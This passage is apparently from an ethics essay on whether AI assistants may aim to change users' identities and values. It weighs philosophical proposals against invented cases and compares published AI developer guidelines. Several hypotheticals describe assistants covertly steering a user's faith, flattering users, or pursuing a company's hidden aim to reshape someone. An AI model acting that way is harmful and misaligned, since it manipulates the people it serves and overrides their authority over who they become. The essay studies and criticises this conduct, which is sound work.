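| Detailed memory | An old friend | In degree, with more detail but usually only the user's own account |
| Agreeableness | A flatterer | By design |
| No needs of its own | A therapist during a session | In kind, if current systems have no needs |
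| Predicting desires | A spouse who orders for both | In degree, and by design where the product acts first |
| Control by a company | A newspaper's advice column | In kind for hosted companions, but not for one the user controls |
| Reach | A national curriculum or an advertising campaign | In degree, but new in combination with private conversation |

The sceptic can match almost every row with a person or an institution, but needs a different one each time. Advertisers reach millions of people who don't confide in them. Ruth tells her friend Dawn her secrets, but Dawn has no influence over strangers in other cities. A hosted assistant can combine a friend's access with an advertiser's reach, and the company that controls it can change its manner overnight. Comparing the assistant with Dawn alone therefore understates its developer's responsibility, even if Dawn might have given every one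 of the same replies.

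## Helping users who want to change

Ruth never asked her assistant to make her more independent, but some people do ask for help changing themselves. Four invented users serve as examples. Priya wants to become braver, because in meetings she agrees with whoever spoke last. Callum wants to leave a political movement that has filled his evenings since he was nineteen. Daniel has moved to a city where he knows no other believers, and he wants to keep his faith. Moira wants to stop wanting to drink, which is a bigger request than help drinking less.

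### What a request settles

An assistant that agrees to help Moira aims to change her identity. It chooses replies because they lead her to see the evening glass as a habit rather than part of who she is, and it would try others if those stopped working. By the tests used to sort Joyce's four assistants, it would look much like the one that worked for the retraining firm, but its aim is Moira's own. She formed that aim before the assistant did anything, and it is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. She can also drop it, whereas the firm would have kept its aim whatever Joyce wanted.

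Daniel's case shows that staying the same can take as much influence as changing. Without help, he would probably drift away from a faith that nobody around him shares. An assistant that finds him a congregation and something to read on Thursdays counters that drift with his permission.

However, a user who asks for one change hasn't agreed to every other change that might help bring it about. An assistant could give Priya the courage she asked for by teaching her to despise cautious people, but she didn't ask to feel that way about them. Callum might get out of his movement fastest by joining its rivals, but he didn't ask for that either.

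The assistant may also have influenced the request. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* discusses someone who must choose between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher when neither option is better. It suggests that talking to an AI may help such a person find a reason to commit, such as wanting to be someone who takes responsibility for others' well-being. It also raises the objection that a person who adopts a reason the AI produced has handed over authorship of the decision. If Priya began to talk about bravery only after her assistant had used the word, her request is weaker evidence of what she wanted.

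A user's request can also conflict with what they say later. Moira makes her request in March. In June, an hour before a wedding, she writes that she never really had a problem and wants the assistant to drop the subject. Both messages come from Moira, and in March she didn't say what the assistant should do if she later asked it to stop.

### Holding to the first values or following the new ones

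Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to the values and aspirations the user holds now. An adviser that always kept to the starting values would go on defending Daniel's faith after he had reasoned his way out of it, while one that always adjusted would agree with Moira before every wedding.

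General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with people. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of AI coaching, cites an analysis of 11 models whose replies affirmed users 49% more than human replies did. Participants rated the more sycophantic replies higher and trusted them more.

Persistent memory pulls the other way, and the model by Tomašev and colleagues makes it possible to work out what a heavy anchor costs. Suppose a person's circumstances change steadily, so that the values that would suit them drift by a fixed amount each week, and experience closes a fixed share of the gap each week. If we leave out friends and chance, their equations imply that the person will trail behind by:

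lag = (drift / share closed by experience) × (1 + α / λ)

α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate of the user. With a drift of 0.01 and a share of 0.1, a person trails by 0.1 without an assistant and by 0.3 with one for which α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants may do better to adapt than to keep the strength of their influence constant.

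Faster updating shortens the lag, but it would also make an assistant quicker to accept what Moira wrote before the wedding. The equations have no term to distinguish personal development from an excuse when someone's stated values change.

### Advice that narrows the gap

Lang's solution begins with the choice between generic and personalised advisers. A generic adviser has a fixed set of beliefs. Father Justin, a Catholic chatbot that offers advice on faith, is one example. Daniel might well pick something like it today, but if he came to doubt, it could only defend its doctrine, because it cannot revise its commitments. Lang prefers personalised advisers, which start from what the user cares about and can change along with the user. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, had made a related proposal for language models trained on a person's own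 writing and other data about them.

Lang's adviser collects information through questionnaires or interviews, and perhaps from the user's online behaviour or wearable devices. Lang favours a mixture, since people can be wrong about themselves and behavioural data can be hard to interpret. From this information the adviser builds two models, one of the user as they are now and one of their aspirational self, the person they want to become. When the user asks something, the adviser compares the two and gives the advice it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them.

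In Lang's example, a generous host offers a meat dish to a homestay guest. If the guest aspires to be a strict vegetarian, the adviser would presumably suggest politely declining. If the guest only wants to be more thoughtful about food, accepting the dish might fit that aim.

The aspirational self should also include limits on how the user is willing to become that person. Someone may want to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and exercise, but not in a single month by any means necessary. This deals with part of Priya's problem, because the braver Priya she imagines is presumably still kind to timid colleagues.

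Suppose the guest is a lapsed vegetarian who had planned to give up meat again. The adviser mentions the plan, and the guest replies that this isn't who they are or want to be. Lang sees three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the guest may say | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The models were wrong | They never held this value | Correct the models |
| The guest's values have changed | They no longer hold it | Update the models |
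| The guest is giving in to temptation or lacks self-knowledge | Either of these | Question the claim before accepting it |

On Lang's account, an adviser solves the Anchoring Problem if it can reliably tell temptation from a change in values. This is difficult because a person who is only tempted to eat meat will say whatever a person with new values would say.

### Reasoning with the user

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing exchange in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. If someone held a value last month and now denies it, the adviser asks what has changed. It expects a fuller explanation for a sudden and important change than for a small one with an obvious cause. The user has to prove only that the new values really are new, not that they are right. The adviser cannot veto a decision, but it can decline to revise its models until it has heard enough. If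 the evidence remains unclear, it leaves them unchanged and waits.

By default, an AI adviser should support the values a person endorses on reflection. But it must leave that support open to challenge, because an impulse the person disapproves of may be the start of something better. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong to do so.

In another of Lang's examples, a utilitarian user hears that he should give his excess wealth to charity and replies that utilitarianism is too demanding. He may have found a flaw in the theory, or he may have looked for one because he disliked the idea of donating. The adviser asks whether he used to believe the theory, how he felt about it implying that he should donate, and whether other commitments once seemed too demanding until he fulfilled them. It might turn out that he now accepts only a duty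 to prevent serious harm when this takes little sacrifice, or that he was never a utilitarian and hadn't realised it.

Feelings provide some evidence too. For Lang, feeling that one has betrayed one's own standards points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old aim points to a real change. Moira would fit the first case if she wakes up the day after the wedding feeling that she has let herself down, and Daniel would fit the second if his prayers have come to sound like someone else's words.

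Treating guilt as a sign of weakness works badly for Callum. His movement taught him that people who leave are traitors, so he feels like one whenever he misses a meeting. An AI adviser that first met him as a loyal member could read his guilt as weakness and steer him back. Lang treats such feelings as only one kind of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh, and Huckleberry Finn also felt guilty about helping Jim escape slavery. Still, the mistake would most harm people whose group has trained them to feel guilty, and they may need help the most.

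Co-reasoning also favours people who argue well. Moira could probably argue better for drinking at six o'clock on a Friday than Callum could ever argue for leaving. Lang leaves to further work how to design advisers for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion. The proposal is philosophical, and there is little experimental evidence to judge it by. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that studies of how moral advisers influence people remain scarce.

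### Who runs the adviser

Lang's design concentrates on the adviser and its user. Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that this neglects the power of whoever runs the adviser. The objection draws on the "liberalism of fear", a view associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, which puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. Here the evil is someone using the adviser to manipulate people in a weaker position. For example, a drinks company would find a detailed model of what Moira wants, and of when her resolve fails, as useful as she does.

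Queloz doubts that co-reasoning would protect the user, since she and the AI adviser are unequal. In a dispute about what she really values, the adviser could tell her that she "felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The adviser might be wrong, but she would find such a record hard to argue with.

Queloz also worries that personalisation leads people to treat injustices as problems to fix in themselves. Suppose Priya keeps quiet because her employer sacks people who complain. An adviser could spend a year building up her courage, even though the problem lies with her employer and affects her colleagues too.

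Queloz therefore proposes three political constraints on personalised advisers:

- the priority of non-domination: protecting users from domination comes before serving their aspirations better
- the public contestability of operative norms: the public can challenge the rules by which an adviser works
- the recognition of non-personalisable civic burdens: some burdens fall on people as citizens, and an adviser should not treat them as matters of self-improvement

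Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts the priority of non-domination and supports public contestability, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. But Lang thinks an adviser would no longer be personalised if it pressed civic burdens on users who didn't care about them. A personalised adviser would help users with political aims pursue them.

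Lang answers the objection about domination by saying that an adviser built to the blueprint would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence the user only through the adviser's basic assumptions, such as its theory of how values change, which the adviser could disclose. Lang treats getting companies to follow the blueprint as a separate problem and admits that compliance would be hard to verify.

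Lang's reply to Queloz defends the blueprint better than it defends any likely product. The company behind a hosted assistant trains the model, writes its standing instructions and can replace both, so the user is never the only source of what the assistant says. Queloz's objection is about that company, and Lang's reply assumes the company will behave well.

Lang agrees that people would find the evidence from the 132 occasions hard to resist, and thinks they should. It would be reasonable to take that much evidence seriously if it came from thirty close friends and relatives, or if a person found the same pattern in their own diary.

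Thirty friends, though, have seen Moira in different places, and their mistakes are partly independent. The 132 entries all come from one system, which also chose what to record, and Mao and colleagues found that models often record a user's claim with more authority than the user gave it. The sample may also be skewed. If Moira mostly opens the app on mornings when she is ashamed of the night before, she will seem from the record always to want to stop. A fairer adviser would show her the entries and their dates, and let her explain what was going on.

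### The case against personalised moral advisers

Another objection would apply even if the provider were perfectly honest. It starts from an earlier article by Queloz, *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), which considers someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting. They may know every relevant consideration and still have to ask which ones matter most to them. In answering, they discover or settle something about themselves, and nobody else can do this for them.

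In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) argues against tailoring AI moral advisers to their users. As Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, a personalised adviser extrapolates conservatively from the commitments a user already has, which may leave the user less room to develop morally. Leuenberger prefers a generalist adviser that exposes people to competing views. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger also warns that people who constantly use AI to find the music, career or political candidate they like may forget how to do it themselves.

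A personalised adviser would tend to find Daniel reasons for belief that fit its stored profile of him as a believer. A general-purpose adviser would also show him religious and secular arguments he had never thought to look for, and some of the religious ones might serve him better than his own.

Lang can answer that co-reasoning does more than extrapolate, because its models are open to revision and it would often direct people to other influences. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) builds on Leuenberger's argument but argues that generalist advisers have fundamental limits too, because moral values don't form a single consistent system.

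The better design probably depends on the request. Moira has made up her mind and is struggling to act on it, so a balanced presentation of the case for drinking wouldn't help her. Callum hasn't yet worked out what he believes apart from the movement, so he might benefit from some opposition.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe a prototype for something like his situation. Their chatbot, CONSIDER, argues for a coherent view opposed to the user's on a divisive moral question. They designed it to clarify the user's values and do not count agreement as success. They follow John Stuart Mill, who thought that an opposing view may be true or partly true, or may at least force people to understand why they disagree with it.

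They also criticise chatbots that try to move people towards the middle of a scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the chatbot. The same doubt applies to Lang's gap. If Priya comes to resemble the braver person in her adviser's model, the gap narrows whether she has grown or merely complied.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

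Daniel asked for help in the spring. By autumn he goes to church less and is no longer sure he minds. How much should his request count now?

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* sets out one way to calculate an answer, the weighted average already tried on Joyce's decision. Joyce's example left out past selves, but the full method counts their values too, while relying only on the person's present beliefs about what will happen. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew compares a person to a collective whose members have different values, and explains that the book followed a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child.

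Suppose Daniel's selves would score his options as follows. The future Daniel here is the one who has left the faith.

| | Past Daniel | Present Daniel | Future Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Changing | 2 | 5 | 9 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, staying comes out ahead:

staying = 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.1

changing = 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.6

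With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, changing wins:

staying = 0.1 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.7

changing = 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.7

An adviser that held to Daniel's earlier values would in effect give all the weight to his past self, and one that followed his current values would give it all to his present self. Both would tell him to stay. Only his future self favours leaving, so the right advice depends on how much weight to give a self who doesn't exist yet. A promise he made to his parents might be a reason to give his past self more weight. He may also have forty years ahead of him, which might be a reason to give more to his future self.

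### A future self who approves

The calculation treats the future scores as given, but an assistant can change them. For example, the weights that favoured staying could remain the same while Daniel's assistant spends the winter dwelling on the hypocrisy of his old congregation. Afterwards, Daniel would score staying at 3 and changing at 10.

staying = 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.5

changing = 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.9

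This time, changing wins, even though the weights are the same and so are the scores given by the past Daniel and the Daniel of that autumn. The developer could cite this result to justify the winter's work, but the same method could equally have justified the reverse. If the assistant had instead produced a devout Daniel who scored staying at 9 and changing at 3, staying would have won by 7.3 to 3.8.

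Pettigrew discusses a similar problem with nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. One test of a nudge is whether the person it affected judges it legitimate afterwards. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test has the same weakness as Lena's later endorsement when the nudge is towards a transformative experience. Pettigrew looks for a better test in the weighted average, which also includes the person's selves from before the nudge.

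This gives some protection to people with firm views. If the present Daniel scored staying at 8 and changing at 3, the winter's work would fail, by 6.5 to 4.9. He was easy to sway because he was almost undecided, and undecided people are among the most likely to take such a question to an assistant night after night. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. The question about autonomy is needed because the weighted sum leaves out how the future Daniel came by his scores.

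Moira's assistant also aims to turn her into someone who will approve of its work. But she described that person herself in March, before the assistant had any influence on her, and she asked to become someone who is glad not to want a drink. Daniel asked for help keeping his faith, so his approval after losing it cannot substitute for permission.

Lang's model of the aspirational self can go wrong in the same way if the assistant guesses at what the user hasn't said. Lang grants that people may accept false claims about themselves from an adviser they trust, and that these claims can then come true. If users have no strong view about how much influence they want, the adviser should by default keep to plain statements of fact. Otherwise, Priya's assistant might guess that she wants to be a leader, add this to its model of her and advise her accordingly. She could end up running the department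 and enjoying it, though she had asked only for the nerve to disagree in meetings.

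## Whether developers should rule out the aim

Priya asked for the nerve to disagree in meetings, and her assistant's guess about her ambitions turned her into a head of department. Her assistant's developer could have prevented this with a rule about when the assistant may aim to change who a user is. Four possible rules differ in how much they allow:

- the strict rule: never aim to change a user's identity
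- the request rule: do so only when the user asks
- the endorsement rule: do so when the user would approve on reflection
- the public-goods rule: do so for the sake of recognised public goods, such as health or public safety

All four concern the aim of changing what a user identifies with, whether a developer, a training process or a model selects behaviour for that effect. A developer that follows any of them still has to look for and reduce side effects.

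Two more invented users help compare the rules. Noor, 15, changed schools in September and eats lunch alone. She talks to an assistant until midnight, and lately she describes herself as someone who "doesn't do friends". Gareth, 31, lost his warehouse job and began by asking an assistant about housing waiting lists. Two months later he asks it for proof that immigrants are behind every closure in his town, and he has started calling himself a soldier. Neither has asked for help changing.

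### What each rule permits

| Rule | Priya, who wants coaching | Noor, who is lonely | Gareth, who is drifting into extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Practice at disagreeing, but no work on her sense of who she is | Comfort, facts and the names of people who could help | Corrections to his facts, and a refusal to write propaganda |
| Request | Coaching towards the braver person she described | Nothing more unless she asks, and her age limits what a request can settle | Nothing more until he asks for a way out |
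| Endorsement | Coaching, and perhaps changes she never asked for | Leading her to see herself as someone who has friends | Drawing him away, if the developer predicts that he will be grateful |
| Public goods | Nothing more, unless someone counts assertiveness as a public good | Leading her to see herself as someone who has friends, for the sake of children's health | Drawing him away, for the sake of public safety |

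The strict rule still allows an assistant to change how users see themselves as a side effect of other help. Priya could rehearse an awkward budget meeting fifty times and become braver, as long as the assistant chose the exercises to prepare her for the meeting. The same exercises would break the rule if the assistant chose them to make her think of herself as brave. Moira, who asked to stop wanting to drink, would lose much more under the rule than Priya, because she wants help changing what she identifies with.

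As Lena's case showed, the endorsement rule is weak because an influence can produce the approval that excuses it. Three years later, Gareth might be grateful to whoever got him out of the movement, but he might be just as grateful to his recruiter if he had joined fully instead. Kanwal and Tran reduce the problem by making reflective endorsement one of several limits, so Gareth's approval alone would not be enough to allow a change.

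The public-goods rule replaces Gareth's judgment with somebody else's. Almost everyone would accept preventing violence as a public good. People would agree less about patriotism, thrift, religious observance or having children, all of which governments have promoted.

### Arguments for a strict rule

People have authority over their own lives, and who they become is a large part of those lives. A developer that sets out to make Noor sociable is making a decision that belongs to Noor and, because she is 15, partly to her parents. Akhlaghi expresses the same idea in proposing a right to discover who one will become. This authority counts against the endorsement and public-goods rules, because both let someone else start the change. But Priya exercised her authority when she asked for coaching, so respect for it gives a developer no reason to refuse her.

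A defender of the strict rule can answer that Priya's consent is a weaker justification than it appears. She doesn't yet know what being braver is like, and her assistant may have given her the idea of becoming braver. Once the coaching starts to work, it also changes her, perhaps into someone who no longer wants to withdraw her consent.

All of this is also true of psychotherapy, yet most people think adults can consent to it. Therapists manage the problem by agreeing on goals with the client and reviewing them. Similarly, an assistant could tell Priya which methods it plans to use and stop on a set date unless she renews the request. As Kanwal and Tran note, bioethicists separate preferences that a person forms autonomously from those formed under coercion or illness. On that approach, doubts about consent are a reason to consider the person's condition when they asked, not to reject every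 request. This answer is weaker for Noor, and for anyone who asks at two in the morning after an argument, because an assistant has only the text to go on, whereas a therapist can see that a client is in no state to decide and suggest waiting.

Mistakes about identity are also hard to undo. Noor loses an hour if an assistant gives her the wrong bus time, but she may spend years in friendships that exhaust her if it wrongly decides that she needs to become outgoing. By then, she may not remember preferring anything else. A developer's mistake can also reach millions of users at once.

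Kanwal and Tran draw a more moderate conclusion from the same uncertainty, proposing that the less sure a system is about what a person wants, the more it should favour actions that keep the person's options open. An assistant could tell Noor about the drama club and the school counsellor without deciding whether she is shy by nature or only new. But leaving people alone can also have permanent results. If Gareth takes part in an attack, nothing anyone says to him afterwards will help his victims. The difficulty of undoing mistakes is therefore a good reason to take small steps that people can review, but only sometimes a reason to do nothing.

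The best argument for the strict rule is that developers have commercial motives. Under both the endorsement and public-goods rules, someone has to judge whether the aim is acceptable, and unless someone else steps in, that will be the company that profits from the answer. The firm that wanted to detach Joyce from nursing would predict that she would thank it. A maker of AI companions could point out that loneliness damages health and that its product treats loneliness. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue or unproductive time on its site, but the company still decides what counts as a benefit. OpenAI's experience with the flattering version of GPT-4o showed how easily the company can mistake users' approval for benefit.

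Private schools and clinics, like AI companies, can earn money from the people they change, and governments regulate them without forbidding the work. A strict rule against aiming to change users' identities or values would also leave the financial motive in place. A company that earns more from dependent users could let those changes happen as side effects and never write down the aim. But the rule could be enforced without proof that users ended up worse off, because an employee who writes "get them to see themselves as one of us" in a product plan has already broken it.

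### Arguments for deliberate shaping

Kanwal and Tran argue that people construct their preferences partly by using things and dealing with others, so any system that structures what people do will affect what they come to want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed. In another, people randomly assigned to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Kanwal and Tran conclude that if neutrality is impossible, developers should take responsibility for their influence and govern it.

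However, the strict rule forbids only the aim of shaping users, so a developer can follow it without making its assistant's influence neutral. Suppose a developer has to release one of two versions of an assistant, and finds that one makes users slightly more independent and the other makes them slightly more devoted to their families. It could pick the more accurate version, pick the one with the smaller effect, or let users choose. It would break the rule only if it picked a version because it preferred the kind of people its users would become.

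Other institutions also try to shape what people want, and this comparison is harder to answer. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and Kanwal and Tran find the same idea in modern democratic theory, which holds that institutions should develop tolerance, fairness and civic participation. Public health agencies treat the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and try to change it. Feminist and critical race scholars add that unequal power shapes what people want, including how far they speak up for themselves. Other people may have partly caused Priya's timidity. If so, leaving it alone would protect their influence on her as well as her freedom.

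Schools and health agencies are publicly accountable in ways that an AI company isn't. Parents can read a school's curriculum and vote for the people who set it, and a health agency answers to a government for a limited list of goods. The scholars' point about inequality is a reason to think that a person's existing preferences may deserve less deference than they usually get. But it doesn't give a developer the authority to reshape those preferences, particularly as its own staff grew up in the same unequal society.

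But the comparison does show that shaping someone's identity on purpose is not always wrong. If a primary school uses an AI tutor to help children think of themselves as readers, the school is using authority it already had. The public-goods rule is most plausible in cases like this, where an institution with a mandate sets the aim openly and is accountable for the results, and least plausible where a developer decides on its own which good to promote and pursues it in private conversations.

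### The costs of holding back

Under the strict and request rules, an assistant could correct Gareth's claims about the closures. He might concede every point and still go to the meetings, because he likes the company and likes being a soldier. Getting him out would require offering him another way to see himself, and an assistant that followed either rule could not set out to do that unless he asked. Kanwal and Tran would object to this limit. They say that intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency when existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

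The benefit of an exception depends partly on how well a developer could identify people like Gareth. Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and 1 in 10,000 of them is drifting into violent extremism. A classifier finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the classifier's accuracy would be good for such a task.

people correctly flagged = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

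people wrongly flagged = 99,990,000 × 0.01 = 999,900

For each person like Gareth, the assistant would try to change the identity of about 111 people who were in no such danger. Many of them would be students, journalists, worried relatives or people with unpopular but peaceful politics. A better classifier would improve the ratio, but the harm also depends on what the assistant does with the people it flags. Openly asking whether they would like to talk to somebody who has left a group like Gareth's would do little harm to a student writing an essay, whereas secretly trying to change how they see themselves would wrong nearly all of them.

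Another objection to the strict rule is that nobody can check it, because a developer can call any change in its users a side effect. The rule may therefore restrain only honest companies. But aims leave evidence in training rewards, standing instructions and the reasons staff give for keeping a feature. Requests also leave a record, so the request rule is no harder to check. The endorsement rule is harder to check because outsiders would have to assess a prediction about what someone would think under conditions that may never arise.

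### Limiting the amount of influence

A rule could avoid the question of aims by restricting how far a system moves people, whatever the reason. Kanwal and Tran call this bounded influence. They compare a person's expected preferences with a system to those the same person would have under a baseline, such as having no system at all, and add up the gaps:

total influence = gap in month 1 + gap in month 2 + … + gap in month T

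The system must keep this total within a budget. It must also keep each gap below a fixed limit, which prevents sudden shifts.

Suppose Gareth's hostility to immigrants would stay at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he had no assistant. With one, it falls by 0.1 a month for three months and then stays at 0.5 for the rest of the year. The monthly gaps between the two paths are 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.3 for ten months, for a total of 3.3. An assistant that raised another man's hostility from 0.5 to 0.8 on the same timetable would also score 3.3, so the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. It also penalises lasting changes more than temporary ones. If Gareth slid back to 0.8 in the fourth month, the total would be only 0.6, well within the developer's budget.

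The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the developer compared the assistant with a good youth worker who would have brought Gareth down to 0.5 at the same pace, every gap would be zero. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention suits preventing manipulation but not cases where someone is already on a harmful path. Choosing the baseline therefore brings back the disagreement the measure seemed to avoid, because someone must decide what would have been a good influence on Gareth.

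A limit on influence is still useful as a warning, because a developer can notice that its assistant has changed people more than intended without knowing whether the change is good. Kanwal and Tran think that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a timetable app would face almost none and a companion with a long memory would face many.

Their limit on factual error is easier to apply to Gareth. A system must not make people more mistaken about the facts on which their preferences depend, but it may help correct their mistakes where good evidence exists. The limit does not apply to moral disagreement. In their earlier research, correcting students' inaccurate theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. Any of the four rules would allow an assistant to correct Gareth's figures, which might likewise change what he wants.

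### Whether people want AI to influence them

Surveys seldom ask people whether an AI system should be allowed to change who they are. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each had written a few sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave, and the researchers sorted the answers by the values they expressed.

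| View of AI that influences users or shows bias | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed it | 265 | 18% |
| Mixed or unclear | 5 | under 1% |
| Asked for it | 12 | about 1% |
| Didn't mention it | 1,218 | 81% |

No other trait attracted as much opposition. Human-like behaviour came second, with 5% rejecting it and 9% wanting it. People who opposed influence mainly either wanted the AI to leave decisions to them or feared bias. The biases they feared ranged from a Western or "white male eurocentric" slant to a "woke/liberal" one, and they suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of causing them. This is a problem for the public-goods rule because the same people and bodies would decide which goods to recognise.

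The share who would object if asked directly probably differs from 18%, because four in five participants never raised the subject. The 18% also includes people who complained only about bias, and they might welcome honest persuasion. Half of the participants took 13 minutes or less to answer about 20 questions, so Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as first thoughts. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

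A few participants wanted moral influence without calling it that. One asked for an AI that would guide everyone "in a good way", and another for one that would encourage people to care about others and all life. The researchers counted such answers as requests for helpfulness and friendship. People may therefore dislike influence in general but welcome the kind they agree with.

Participants also often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. Their examples were mostly about things like rude language or sounding human, so they don't show that people would accept a change of identity on request. But the distinction is similar to the request rule.

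### Asking first

The arguments for a strict rule are strongest against the endorsement and public-goods rules and weakest against the request rule. The developer of a general-purpose assistant therefore has good reason to adopt the request rule for adults. The request should be specific, and the user should be able to withdraw it at any time. If a user mentions sometimes thinking of going freelance, the assistant should not treat that as a request.

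Reflective endorsement can still serve as a veto. Suppose the fastest way for Priya's assistant to make her braver were to quietly remind her of every colleague who had talked over her. She asked for bravery, but if she would be angry to discover the method, the assistant shouldn't use it. When a prediction about what she would think can only restrict what a developer may do to her, a self-serving prediction does less damage than it would if it could justify a method.

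In Gareth's case, a developer can aim to prevent violence without aiming to change who he is. Its assistant can refuse to help him plan or recruit, tell him why, and offer the number of an organisation that helps people leave such groups. It can offer the number again a week later. If he rings and agrees to it, people with training and a public duty can work with him on his sense of who he is. This approach will fail to reach some people whom covert steering would have turned away from violence, and someone who gives enough weight to their victims may reject it for that reason. But a company that covertly steers users for a good cause also builds the means to steer them for other causes, and users could not tell which cause it was serving.

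Noor's age justifies protecting her more, but not deciding for her whether she becomes very outgoing or someone with one good friend. An assistant can aim to keep her in contact with other people, for example by ending the conversation at a reasonable hour and asking whether any adult at school knows about her situation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition lists red lines for all uses of the models, one of which rules out use for "manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes" (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current edition, of 29 October 2026, with an earlier version and found the red lines unchanged. This red line doesn't mention identity, and the list that includes manipulation opens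 with the words "targeted or scaled", so it is unclear whether it covers a slow, untargeted push on someone like Ruth.

In the same list, OpenAI also commits to never letting personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products override anything in the Spec above the level of a guideline, the Spec's weakest level of authority. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. The retraining firm could therefore personalise its assistant more freely than OpenAI could, though the red line on manipulation would still apply. The October 2025 edition also had a section headed "Respect real-world ties", instructing the assistant to support a user's connections to the wider world even if the user saw it as a companion.

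The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec goes further into the subject and is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is an aim to change users, but it concerns their abilities more than their identities.

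The new text bears directly on the endorsement rule. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, an assistant could ask Noor whether she misses having friends, but it could not begin turning her into a sociable person on the assumption that she would be glad later.

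Some of the defaults resemble the request rule. The model should approach questions objectively, but Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. It should not infer that they want this merely from what it thinks they want to hear. A new subsection on context covers memories and earlier conversations. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising. Ruth's assistant would have failed that standard when it turned a complaint about one inspection into praise for how she was handling her mother's care.

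Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Gareth's case would be difficult for someone consulting the Spec, because respecting his agency and preventing harm would require different responses. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German report on the new guidance about memory, adds that the Spec describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect it, and only use can show how closely they do.

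Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles of action. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that discomfort as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also forbids businesses that build on Claude from using it to manipulate users against their own interests, and this ban would cover the retraining firm's hidden instruction.

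Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would return to a trusted person who cares about them, not out of compulsion. It considers dependence acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone might when they rely on Claude to write code without learning to write it themselves. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about their having other support too.

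Anthropic also counts supporting a person's growth as a form of care, and it hopes that Claude will help people become "smarter and saner" in ways they would endorse. This wording leaves more room for the endorsement rule than OpenAI's does. Its passages on manipulation and dependence would rule out many bad ways of changing a user, but they don't settle whether Claude may try, on its own initiative, to change who somebody is when its methods are honest and it expects the person to approve.

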